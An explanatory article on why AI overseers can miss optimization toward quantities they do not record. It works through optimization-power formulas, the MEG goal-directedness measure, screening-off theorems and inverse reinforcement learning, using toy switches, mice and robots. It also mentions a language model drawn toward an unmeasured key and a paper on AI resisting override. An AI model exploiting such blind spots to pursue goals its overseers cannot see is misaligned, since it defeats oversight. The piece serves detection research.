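# AI systems that steer quantities their overseer does not measure

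## How the choice of variables decides what optimization is visible

In the study of AI systems, optimization means moving some part of the world into a condition that would otherwise be unlikely. A chess program does this to the position on a board, and a thermostat does it to the temperature of a room. AI safety researchers want to detect optimization because an AI system may be working toward something its developers did not intend or notice. The natural test is to choose some variables, record them while the system runs, and check whether the system pushes any of them in a consistent direction. But if the system pushes on a quantity the researchers did not choose, the records may look the same as if it pushed on nothing.

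An *overseer* is the person, team or automated process that checks what an AI system is doing. The *state* of the world is its full condition at one moment. An overseer works only with a *description* of the state, which is the set of variables it records or reasons with, and many states share the same record. If a log holds only a room's temperature, its entry is 21 °C for every arrangement of furniture, people and air molecules compatible with that temperature.

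A system *steers* a quantity, called its *target*, when it acts so that the quantity ends up in a narrow range from many starting points and despite disturbances. A *side effect* is a change that the system causes in a quantity it does not steer. For example, an electric heater with a thermostat steers the temperature of a room and also raises the electricity bill. If someone opens a window, the heater runs until the temperature recovers, but it does nothing to push the bill back up if the household gets a discount.

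### Two definitions of optimization

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a number for how much optimization has taken place. The calculation needs a preference ordering over outcomes and a measure of the space of outcomes, which for a finite space can be a simple count. Take the outcome that actually occurred, count the outcomes that rank at least as high, divide by the number of possible outcomes, and take minus the base-2 logarithm:

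$$\text{optimization power} = -\log_2 \frac{\text{outcomes at least as preferred}}{\text{all possible outcomes}}$$

The result is in bits. In an example from the post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a system reaches the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight outcomes are at least that good, which corresponds to 2 bits. If only one outcome in a million were at least as good as the one reached, the result would be about 20 bits.

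The choice of variables affects both inputs to this formula. Each possible outcome is a combination of values for the listed variables, so two outcomes that differ only in an unlisted variable count as one, and no preference ordering over the list can rank one above the other. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a single switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. An agent forces the switch to the good setting without knowing its previous position. The second law of thermodynamics requires the agent to dump one bit of entropy somewhere else, for instance by radiating a photon of waste heat into space. The agent has made the one variable it cares about more orderly without making the universe as a whole more orderly, and the photon is a side effect. An observer who tracked photons and ignored the switch would find one extra bit of disorder and no optimization.

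The probabilities assigned to outcomes matter as much as the choice of variables. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* points out that counting configurations overstates optimization when a system moves into a small set of outcomes that was likely anyway. Weighting outcomes by probability fixes this, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* takes the weights from a default distribution, which is roughly what would happen if the system did not act. If a system always turns on a switch that would have been on half the time by default, it has done 1 bit of optimization. If the switch would have been on nine times in ten, the system has done 0.15 bits, and if only one time in a thousand, about 10 bits. One reader commenting on the post thought that finding the right default was basically the entire problem, because obtaining a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert,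 and the formula only reflects this if somebody has already put it into the distribution. That seems right, and it means that an optimization score always depends on somebody's model of what would happen without the system.

The AI researcher Alex Flint later defined an *optimizing system* without using a preference ordering. It is a physical system that tends to evolve from any configuration in a broad set, the basin of attraction, toward a much smaller target set, even when something perturbs it along the way. His simplest example is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly stepping downhill from a guess on the function (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the current guess with another positive number while the program is running, it still converges to the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result if its data were changed like this. A capped bottle of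 water does not meet the definition, because a molecule placed outside the bottle does not tend to go back in.

Here, choosing the variables means choosing the space of configurations, the two sets to compare, and the dimensions along which to perturb the system. A reader of Flint's used a satellite to show how much these choices matter. A satellite without thrusters is not an optimizing system relative to its present orbit, because after a nudge it settles into a different one. It is an optimizing system relative to the set of configurations "wreckage on the Earth's surface", because atmospheric drag brings it down from a wide range of low orbits. If the satellite has thrusters that hold its orbit, the orbit becomes the target and drag becomes the disturbance.

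### Three switches

A toy case shows how a description hides optimization. In each round, the environment sets three switches, A, B and C, at random, with all eight combinations equally likely. A system then acts, and the overseer records what it sees afterward. The system is either the *latch*, which always turns C on, or the *inverter*, which reads A and sets B to the opposite state.

By Yudkowsky's formula, the latch and the inverter each achieve −log₂(4/8) = 1 bit of optimization in every round, because "C is on" holds in four of the eight combinations and so does "A and B differ". Both also pass Flint's test, because the latch turns C back on if someone turns it off, and the inverter flips B if someone flips A.

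Now suppose the overseer logs A and B and checks each of them alone.

| How often the statement holds | No system | Latch | Inverter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is on | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B is on | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A and B differ | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| C is on | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The overseer reads only the top two rows, which are identical in all three columns, so it has no reason to suspect either system.

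The two failures have different causes. C is an *omitted variable*, a target that the overseer could have named and recorded but did not. No analysis of the existing log will find the latch, because A and B are exactly as random with the latch running as without it. "A and B differ" is an *omitted combination*, a target computable from the recorded variables by a formula the overseer did not test. The log already contains evidence of the inverter, since half the rounds read on–off, the other half read off–on, and on–on and off–off never occur.

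Let s be a state, d(s) the overseer's record of it, and q(s) the steered quantity. If two states have the same record but different values of q, no formula applied to the record can recover q in every case, and the overseer needs another sensor. If q(s) = f(d(s)) for some formula f, the record already determines q, but the overseer will see q only if it tries f.

Trying more formulas takes little work with two switches, but the work grows quickly as switches are added. Suppose the overseer logs all three switches, and a third system sets C so that the number of switches in the on position is always even. Each switch is on half the time, and all four combinations of any two switches are equally common, so only a check on all three at once reveals the rule. With twenty switches there are 1,048,575 possible even-or-odd rules, one for every non-empty group of switches, and these are only one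 family of formulas.

The toy example makes the latch harder to detect than it would usually be in practice, because the toy's switches are independent. Real quantities usually depend on one another, so an omitted variable will often leave some statistical trace in the variables that the overseer did record. The strength of that trace is an empirical question, and it may not exceed the noise. In another respect the toy makes detection easier, since "C" and "A differs from B" are both easy to put into words. A target may also be a *missing concept*, one for which the overseer has no short definition in any vocabulary it uses, so it can't appear as a column in the log or as a formula on anyone's list.

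### Inventing optimization by adding variables

A description can also include too many variables. Another reader of Flint's essay objected that an observer can add any number of dummy dimensions to the configuration space and stipulate that each returns to zero after every time step. The basin of attraction then grows without limit while the target set stays the same size, so any system can be made to look like an arbitrarily powerful optimizer. With ten dummy bits added to the three switches, the space has 8,192 configurations, and the latch ends up in four of them. By a plain count, it now achieves 11 bits per round, although the latch itself has not changed.

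A default distribution solves this version of the problem. The dummy bits return to zero whether or not the latch is running, so their default probability of being zero is 1, and they contribute −log₂ 1 = 0 bits. But the same reader had a less artificial example, a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero. The variable is real, and without the program it might have held any value. The program scores 64 bits if the variable is 64 bits wide and 4,096 bits if it is 4,096 bits wide, though the task is hardly any more difficult. The reader tentatively suggested applying Occam's razor by using the simplest adequate configuration space, but doubted that this would fully work, because what counts as simple depends on where an observer starts. A theorem about the length of computer programs shows that any two general-purpose languages agree on the length of the shortest description of an object,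 up to a fixed constant. Nobody in that discussion had an equivalent for optimization, and the reader suspected that there might not be one.

The entropy of a gas similarly depends on which state variables the experimenter chooses to control or observe, and *Local Compositional Complexity* (2025) notes that entropy has been called "anthropomorphic" for this reason. The paper proposes including a variable if doing so shortens the overall description of the detailed state. A dummy dimension would fail this test because it takes space to mention and saves none. Somebody still has to supply the candidate variables, however. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) reaches a similar position from abstract mathematics. A description can be best only relative to the detailed level, the permitted descriptions and the property to maximize, all of which the observer must fix in advance.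 A different property or different constraints may select a different description, and several descriptions may tie.

Another reason compression is a risky criterion for an overseer is that it ranks variables by how many bits they save, regardless of how much anyone cares about them. A switch that decides whether the world is saved holds only one bit, so a rule that keeps only the variables that compress well could easily drop it from a record of a billion bits.

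### Agency relative to a frame

If both definitions of optimization lean on an observer's choices, one might conclude that agency itself does. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, defend that conclusion. They take agency to be a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and argue that any measurement of it must be relative to a *reference frame*. A frame contains four commitments:

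1. A boundary between the system and its surroundings. A person with a walking stick may or may not include the stick.
2. A reference object, such as a set of causal variables, for deciding whether the system is the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its wings; a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over does not do the knocking.
3. A principle for deciding whether the system is meaningfully pursuing a goal.
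4. A choice of which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and unchanging if only a change of rule counts.

An overseer with a list of variables has already made the second commitment, perhaps without noticing. Abel and colleagues rely here on earlier work by Kenton and colleagues, who developed a method for finding agents in causal models and said explicitly that its results depend on the choice of variables. The method can find an agent under one set of variables but not under another plausible set.

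The argument is strongest for the third commitment, because every behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 °C fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 °C", and a rock fits the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour have long known that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. Yudkowsky found the same problem with coin flips. Thirty flips produce one of about a billion possible strings, and if we then choose a preference ordering that ranks this string highest, the coin has achieved 30 bits of optimization. He answered that stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the total description of what the observer sees, even after counting the length of that statement. Otherwise, attributing a goal adds nothing. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a more recent measure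 of how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than chance does, is another principle of this third kind.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they give neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof. Their argument supports a somewhat weaker claim than the word "arbitrary", which they use several times, suggests. They show that for many systems at least two plausible frames conflict, but this does not imply that all frames are equally good. They leave open which principles should select a frame, with predictive usefulness as one candidate.

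Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement reveals only the relation between a system and the observer's modelling framework. One of their arguments is that it is hard to tell how specific a system's goal is. A tennis player might aim to win or to win by a certain margin, and a mouse in a maze might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. If a goal consists of a list of conditions, one can always add another, and it is generally very hard to say which of the two goals the system had.

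### Whether it is a goal, and whether it is held steady

Whether to regard some outcome as a system's goal is a different question from whether the system is in fact holding a particular quantity steady. An overseer who accepts that goals are a matter of interpretation might confuse the two, and conclude that failing to find a goal is only a difference of perspective and that nobody has missed anything.

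*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) separates what the observer chooses from what is physically true of the system. It models an agent and its environment as two machines that affect each other and whose joint state changes by a fixed rule at each time step. The observer specifies a *good set*, the joint states that count as success. For a thermostat, these might be all the states in which the room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty collection of joint states lies entirely inside the good set and the pair never leaves that collection once in it. The authors do not expect the good set to be a physical property of the system, but the rule is physical, and an experimenter can in principle test it. So once someone has chosen a good set, whether the system stays inside it is a fact that does not depend on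 the observer.

The definition of regulation is deliberately permissive. A doorstop satisfies it, and so would the bottle cap, since water inside the bottle stays inside. Steering also requires the quantity to return to its range after something has pushed it out, but even that is not quite enough. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a grid with a black hole, where the mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it moves. Its final position is the same from every starting point and after any disturbance to its path, yet the mouse is not responsible for it. A third comparison rules out such cases by replacing the system's actions with random ones and checking whether the quantity still settles. The mouse still falls into the hole when it moves at random, whereas C goes back to 50/50 when the latch is unplugged.

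Stating the second question in full therefore requires choosing the quantity, the range, the starting points, the disturbances, the period of observation, and the baseline without the system. Changing any of these choices changes the question. Once they are all fixed, an experiment can answer it without any assumption about what the system wants.

The granularity argument is also somewhat weaker here. A system that keeps C on also keeps "A or C is on" true, so either could be the target. Disturbing the system can often show which. If an experimenter turns C off in a round when A is on, "A or C is on" still holds, so a system that defended only that statement would leave C off, whereas the latch turns it back on. No experiment can separate two quantities that agree in every state the experimenter can bring about, but an overseer rarely needs to identify the target that precisely. "A or C is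 on" would hold 75% of the time by default and holds 100% of the time with the latch running, a difference of about 0.4 bits, which is enough to detect the latch.

An overseer who logs only A and B and reports that the latch steers nothing has made a factual error, and anyone could show this by turning C off and watching it come back on. Rajcic and Søgaard, writing about interacting agents that are too complicated to model exactly, say that "Absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence". This applies with more force to a variable that nobody put in the model.

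## A measure of goal-directedness, and how it misses an unmeasured target

An overseer could check the three switches by reading down the columns of a log. For a system that makes many decisions in a partly random environment, a numerical measure of how well its choices fit a goal would help. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is such a measure. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, based it on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

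### How the score works

The paper's running example is a mouse in the middle of a grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse observes which side the cheese is on, then goes left or right.

The calculation begins with a causal model, which consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The mouse's model has three variables: the cheese's position S, the mouse's movement D, and whether the mouse gets the cheese, T. Arrows run from S to D, because the mouse responds to what it observes, and from both S and D to T. The overseer then chooses D as a candidate decision and T as a candidate target, and picks a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome of the target, in this case +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

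A utility function alone doesn't give a forecast, because a system can pursue a goal well or badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore construct a forecast for every level of success. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each choice in each situation. The mouse's average utility can lie anywhere from −1, if it always avoids the cheese, to +1, if it always gets it. For each attainable average, they take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. Any further regularity in the forecast would be an assumption that the goal does not supply. For a single decision, these policies all have the form

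$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta \cdot \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta \cdot \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s])}$$

where β is a "rationality parameter". At β = 0 the policy is a coin flip, a large positive β means that it nearly always takes the better option, and a large negative β means that it nearly always takes the worse one.

The score is the predictive gain of the best of these forecasts over chance:

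$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Pa_D is the set of direct causes of the decision (for the mouse, the cheese's position), and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The average is over what the system actually does. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

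Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. Its average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the most random policy with that average also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time (β = ln 2). Used as a forecast, this policy gives the mouse's choices an average log-probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin-flip forecast gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19 nats. If the mouse always goes toward the cheese, the forecast is always right and the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

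A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving such a policy a negative score, but leave the measure unsigned. The unsigned measure is probably better for an overseer, because a system that reliably lowers a quantity is also steering it. Multiplying the utility function by a constant or adding a constant to it does not change the score, and a system scores 0 on anything it can't affect. The maximum score is the sum of ln |dom(D)| over all decisions, so a system that makes fifty decisions can score far higher than the mouse even if it pursues its goal no more consistently.

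Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures of this kind mix goal-directedness with ability. A mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time might have poor eyesight, or it might be half-hearted, and MEG is 0.19 in both cases. Their alternative divides the system's gain over random behaviour by the largest gain its abilities would allow. On that scale, a short-sighted mouse that does its best scores 1, and a mouse that could succeed every time but does so only 80% of the time scores 0.6. This better measures how hard a model tries at a given task. It is less useful to an overseer looking for an unknown target, because the calculation needs a task with a known payoff and separate tests of the abilities that task requires.

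### Searching when the goal is unknown

An overseer may suspect that a content recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences without knowing in which direction. For such cases, MacDermott and colleagues score each utility function in a family and take the highest score. If the family contains every utility function over a chosen set of variables, the result is the system's goal-directedness toward those variables. For T, which has only two values, the family covers a preference for cheese, a preference against it, and indifference.

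This definition covers combinations of variables as well as single variables. The utility functions over switches A and B include one that is higher when A and B differ, so the inverter scores 0.69 when both switches are on the list. In principle, the measure can therefore detect a target that combines listed variables even if the combination itself isn't listed, but it can still miss a target that depends on an unlisted variable.

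In practice nobody can try every utility function over a large set of variables. The paper gives a search algorithm for *Markov decision processes*, environments in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action:

1. Start with a guess at the utility function, for instance a small neural network with random weights, and a guess at β.
2. Working backwards from the last decision, compute the policy that this utility function and β predict.
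3. Compare the average utility of the real policy with that of the predicted one. If the real policy does better, raise β; if it does worse, lower β.
4. Adjust the network's weights in the direction that improves the forecast.
5. Repeat until the forecast stops improving.

If the utility function is known, step 4 is unnecessary. The quality of the forecast then has a single peak in β, and the procedure finds it. With a neural network there may be many peaks, and the search can stop at a low one, so the result is only a lower bound on MEG. The overseer must also be able to run different policies in the environment, because a log of past behaviour is not enough.

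MacDermott and colleagues tried the algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner. A cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of carrying the agent one square further up than intended. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They measured MEG for the environment's reward, and again by searching over utility functions represented by a network with one hidden layer of 256 units.

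In one experiment, the agent acted at random in a growing share of its moves. As the share rose from 10% to 90%, the score for the environment's reward fell from 2.4 to 0.008 nats, and the score from the search fell from 26.1 to 0.09. Both approached zero, as they should when behaviour becomes random. But at 10% random moves, the intended reward accounted for less than a tenth of the regularity that the search found. This is probably because a stray step near the cliff loses a lot of reward, so the agent's average reward drops to a level that a much more random policy could also reach. An overseer who tested only the intended reward would have concluded that the agent was barely goal-directed.

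In the other experiment they made the task easier by enlarging the goal region, and scored a policy that was optimal for each version.

| Length of goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG found by search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The paper explains that success at an easy task is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization because more policies succeed at it. The results mostly support this, although the score for the true reward rises slightly at four squares. The search score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the true reward does. The search can therefore find a narrower target than the one the designers specified.

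The top row also shows why the search result is only a lower bound. The best score in a family must be at least as high as any member's score, and a network of this size should be able to represent a reward over 40 squares. Yet the search found a score 3.5 nats below that of the true reward. The shortfall is modest here, but CliffWorld is tiny, and the paper warns that the computation may be intractable in larger settings.

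### The mouse with the wrong variable recorded

MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score can be misleadingly low if nobody measures the target, but they do not work through a case. The following numbers apply their definitions to their mouse example and do not appear in their paper.

Take the mouse that always gets the cheese, and suppose the overseer records only the side on which it ends up, F. A utility function over F can favour left, favour right or be indifferent. None of these depends on where the cheese is, so each one forecasts a single probability p of going left, whichever side the cheese is on. Since the cheese is on the left half the time, the mouse goes left half the time, and the average log-probability of its choices is

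$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-p)$$

This is highest at p = ½, where it equals −0.69, the same as for a coin flip. The score is 0 for every utility function over F, even though the mouse always reaches the cheese.

If the overseer also records the cheese's position, the utility functions over S and F together include one that gives +1 when the two agree and −1 when they differ. This function predicts every move correctly, and the score is 0.69. The score for the cheese's position alone would be 0, because the mouse can't move the cheese.

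The measure misses the goal completely only because the cheese is equally often on either side. If the cheese is on the left 80% of the time, so is the mouse, and the score from the final side alone is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. This may be worse for the overseer than a score of zero, because the best-fitting utility function is now a preference for the left. The overseer would report a weak goal that the mouse doesn't have, and a forecast based on that goal would fail as soon as someone put the cheese on the right more often. In both cases, the amount missing from the score is the mutual information between the cheese's position and the mouse's movement, which is how much an observer can learn about one from the other.

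A language model can also be drawn toward something its overseer does not measure. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grids to a goal square. One set of grids had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. A score that depends only on reaching the goal treats the routes alike, but the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. In another set, the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The model reached the goal 98.9% of the time, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% went toward the key. An overseer who recorded only progress toward the goal would have attributed those moves to error. The pull toward the key is weak and may be only a distraction, but it is regular, and an overseer can detect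 it only by recording where the key is.

### Variables that screen off the target

An overseer who doesn't know the target can't simply add it to the list. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that partly makes up for this. A set of variables M *screens off* the decision D from the target T if fixing the values of M blocks every path in the causal diagram that could connect D and T. In that case (Theorem 4.1),

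$$\text{MEG}_T(D) \le \text{MEG}_M(D)$$

so the screening variables score at least as high as the target itself.

The proof is short. Take any utility function over T, and build one over M by giving each value m the average utility of the outcomes that follow from it:

$$U_M(m) = \sum_t P(t \mid m)\, U_T(t)$$

Because M screens off the decision from T, P(t | m) is the same whatever policy the system follows. Every policy therefore has the same average utility under U_M as under U_T, so the two utility functions lead to the same most-random policies and the same forecasts. M allows every forecast that T does and possibly others, so the best forecast from M is at least as good as the best one from T. The paper's informal reading is that an agent that is goal-directed toward next week must also be goal-directed toward tomorrow. In a two-move version of the mouse example, the state of the grid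 after the second move screens off both moves from the reward.

The mouse's final side, F, fails the condition on its own. The mouse's movement affects whether it gets the cheese, T, through where it ends up, and fixing F blocks this path. But fixing F leaves open a second path, which runs from the movement back to the cheese's position, S, which influenced the movement, and from there to T. When it ends up on the left, a cheese-seeker always has the cheese, a cheese-avoider never does, and a coin-flipper does half the time. Since P(T | F) depends on the policy, no fixed number for "left" can stand in for the utility of the cheese. Fixing S as well blocks the second path. S and F together determine whether the mouse has the cheese, whatever its policy.

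The condition has to hold in the causal diagram, so an overseer can't verify it by running a statistical test on one batch of behaviour. In this example, the movement can be worked out exactly from the final side, so once the final side is known, the movement gives no further information about the cheese. A test for independence would pass, but the theorem's conclusion would still be false, because measured goal-directedness is 0 for the final side and 0.69 for the target.

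The theorem is useful because an overseer can choose M without knowing the target T. Suppose M includes every channel through which the system's actions reach the rest of the world, and everything that influenced both its actions and later events. Then M covers any later target, including one the overseer has no concept of. A score near zero on M would rule out a high score on any of these targets, which testing a list of candidates could not do.

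This argument needs the true value of MEG for M, but the search algorithm supplies only a lower bound, so a low result does not rule out a high true value. The overseer also needs a correct causal diagram. If it didn't know that the cheese existed, it would think that the final side screened off everything that happened later, and it would take the score of 0 to mean that the system was not pursuing any later target. So the overseer can use the theorem without knowing the target, but it must know the causal routes to it. Those routes may be easier to identify than the target for a program confined to a few files and one network connection, but they are harder to map for a chatbot, because they run through its millions of users.

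Even when the overseer chooses the right M, a high score does not identify the target. The inequality holds in only one direction, so a system can score high on M and low on any particular outcome downstream of it.

### Too few variables and too many

Screening variables cover more targets the closer they are to the system's actions, but the measure fails if they are the actions themselves. MacDermott and colleagues explain that if the family of utility functions is expressive enough, every deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly what the system did. Their example is a language model scored on the text it outputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model that always picks its most likely token would score ln 100,000, or about 11.5 nats, on every token, whether it was carrying out a plan or producing nonsense.

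The paper's statement holds only when the record also includes whatever the system was responding to. In the mouse example, the final side is just a copy of the action, and the cheese-seeking mouse is deterministic, yet it scores 0 on the final side. The paper makes a related point elsewhere, that the goal-directedness of a system that takes instructions only becomes fully apparent if the instruction is among the target variables. The mouse example also shows what happens when the record contains both the final side and what the mouse was responding to. The scores in this table are again new calculations, except for the two in the first column that the paper gives.

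| Behaviour of the mouse | Gets the cheese (T) | Final side (F) | Cheese's position and final side (S, F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Flips a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Recording the cheese's position recovers the cheese-seeker's score, but in the last column the mouse that always goes left has the same score, as does every other mouse whose movement is fully determined by the cheese's position. The score alone no longer distinguishes a mouse that tracks the cheese from one that ignores it. To tell them apart, the overseer also has to read the fitted utility functions, since one rewards agreement between the mouse's movement and the cheese's position and the other rewards "left". Reading a utility function is easy with four outcomes but much harder when the function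 is a neural network.

The overseer can avoid the trivial result in MEG by leaving the actions out of the target set. "Measuring Goal-Directedness" also mentions penalizing complicated utility functions, which is close to Yudkowsky's answer to the coin-flip problem. With either approach, the overseer still has to decide how much to record. Recording more variables makes it less likely that the one that matters is left out, but it also gives the search more ways to fit behaviour that has no particular target.

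The score also depends on how finely the overseer records a variable. For example, suppose a maze has two corridors to the north and two to the south, and a mouse always picks the one with the cheese. Its score for getting the cheese is ln 4 = 1.39 nats. If the overseer records only whether the mouse ended up in the same half of the maze as the cheese, the best forecast splits its probability evenly between the two corridors in that half, and the score falls to ln 2 = 0.69 nats.

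The result also depends on the choice of which situations to cover. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations that came up, so two almost identical policies can have very different scores if a single early move leads them into different parts of the environment. "Measuring Goal-Directedness" suggests that intervening on the system might separate true goals from ones that only happen to fit, but leaves this to later work. MEG therefore does not currently include the disturbance test that exposed the latch.

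MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a MEG score measures the evidence that a set of variables provides about a system's goal-directedness. They add that "a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness." An overseer should therefore never report a score without the variables it refers to. For example, the mouse's score of 0 on its final side doesn't imply that the mouse has no goal.

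### Is the score about the system or about the model?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that scores such as MEG, their main target, show only how well a model fits a system. Several of their cases are variations on the mouse example.

In one grid there is no cheese. All strategies are then equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed toward whatever it cannot influence. This may count against the informal idea of "optimizing" a goal, but the formula avoids the problem. If every policy has the same average utility, the most random policy is always the coin flip, and every mouse scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest score available in such a grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. That is true, but MEG measures a gain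 over chance, so a score of 0 is no evidence of a goal.

The mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes is a similar case. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt whether the result about targets a system can't affect still applies, since a modeller could represent the two ways in as different states with the same utility. But the score is 0 even without that result, because no policy does better than another when both states have the same utility. The score rises above 0 only if the modeller allows utility functions that value one way in over the other, which changes the target from "in the hole" to "entered from the left".

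The case with two mice is a bigger problem for MEG. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other does, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which MEG's definition does not allow. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. An overseer can avoid the loop by treating the second mouse as part of the environment, but only if the way it responds stays fixed, which is not true when both mice keep adapting to each other. This seriously limits where MEG can be applied, because many AI systems now act among other AI systems and people.

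Rajcic and Søgaard make a more general, philosophical argument that an approach built on Dennett has to give up objective measurement, since several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if they all predict well. Dennett disagreed. In *True Believers*, he called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", and, as *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes him, he added that one can discern it only by adopting a certain predictive strategy. He imagined Martians who predict human behaviour from physics alone, without treating people as having beliefs. In the passage that appears in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he argues that they would miss real patterns in what people do. The overseer that records only the final side is in a similar position, but unlike the Martians, it can't predict what the mouse will do.

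Rajcic and Søgaard reject a stronger claim than MacDermott and colleagues make. MacDermott and colleagues describe a score as relative to the chosen variables, not as a property of the system alone, much as Abel and colleagues argue for agency in general. Once the variables, the decisions and the range of situations are fixed, though, the score is a fact that anyone can check. An overseer who records S and F will get 0.69 for the mouse, one who records only F will get 0 for the same mouse, and each can reproduce the other's number. Rajcic and Søgaard come close to accepting this. They are "amenable" to treating such measures as practical tools, and ask that users state the model's assumptions and keep to settings that suit the model.

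In *The Veto Variable*, a paper on why an AI system might resist human override, Clark (2026) answers the objection that goals are only a matter of interpretation by pointing out that the measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't help with a target that isn't among the candidates. A reader can see which objectives the overseer tried, but can't tell from the score which ones it should have tried.

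One possible solution is to look inside the system. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a neural network's algorithm might reveal which variables it is directed toward, and they hope to apply MEG to utility functions that take the network's internal states as input. Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical about this too. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that goals have no unique signature inside a network, because many different sets of weights can implement the same goal.

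The experiment is too narrow to support that conclusion. It used raw weights, very simple networks, and tasks that involve no action over time. Arghal and colleagues decoded a coarse map, including the goal's approximate location, from a language model's internal activity while it was navigating. However, they knew what to look for because they had placed the goal square themselves.

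## What other goal-detection methods assume about variables

MEG and its main alternatives all leave the choice of variables to the overseer. They differ in where that choice enters the calculation and in what the overseer sees if the true target is missing. In some cases the result gives no hint of a problem, while in others the system does things that the fitted goal can't explain, which a careful overseer could notice.

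### Inferring a reward from chosen features

Reinforcement learning trains a system to earn as much as possible of a given reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* works in the opposite direction: it starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would account for it. The observer usually describes each option by a few features, which in this field means recorded properties such as the length of a route, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. A common model of how the system chooses is

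$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot \phi(a))}{\sum_b \exp(w \cdot \phi(b))}$$

where φ(a) lists the features of option a and w lists their weights. The fitting procedure returns the weights under which the observed choices are most probable. MEG's forecasts have a similar form, but here the weights themselves are the result.

In a constructed example of a missing feature, a delivery robot chooses between a shorter and a longer route on every trip. On half of the trips, exactly one route has a wireless signal, with each route equally likely to have it, and the robot always takes the route with the signal. On all other trips, it always takes the shorter route. The overseer does not record the signal.

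Suppose length is the only feature. The robot takes the shorter route on 75% of trips, so the best-fitting weight for "shorter" is ln 3, or 1.10. The model treats the other 25% of trips as random error, although the robot made no errors.

Now suppose the overseer also records which route follows the main road. This is unrelated to length, but when only one route has a signal, that route follows the main road nine times out of ten. The robot takes the main road 95% of the time when it is the shorter route and 45% of the time when it is the longer one. The fitted weights are 1.57 for "shorter" and 1.37 for "main road". The model therefore implies that the robot prefers main roads almost as strongly as short routes, although the robot ignores the type of road.

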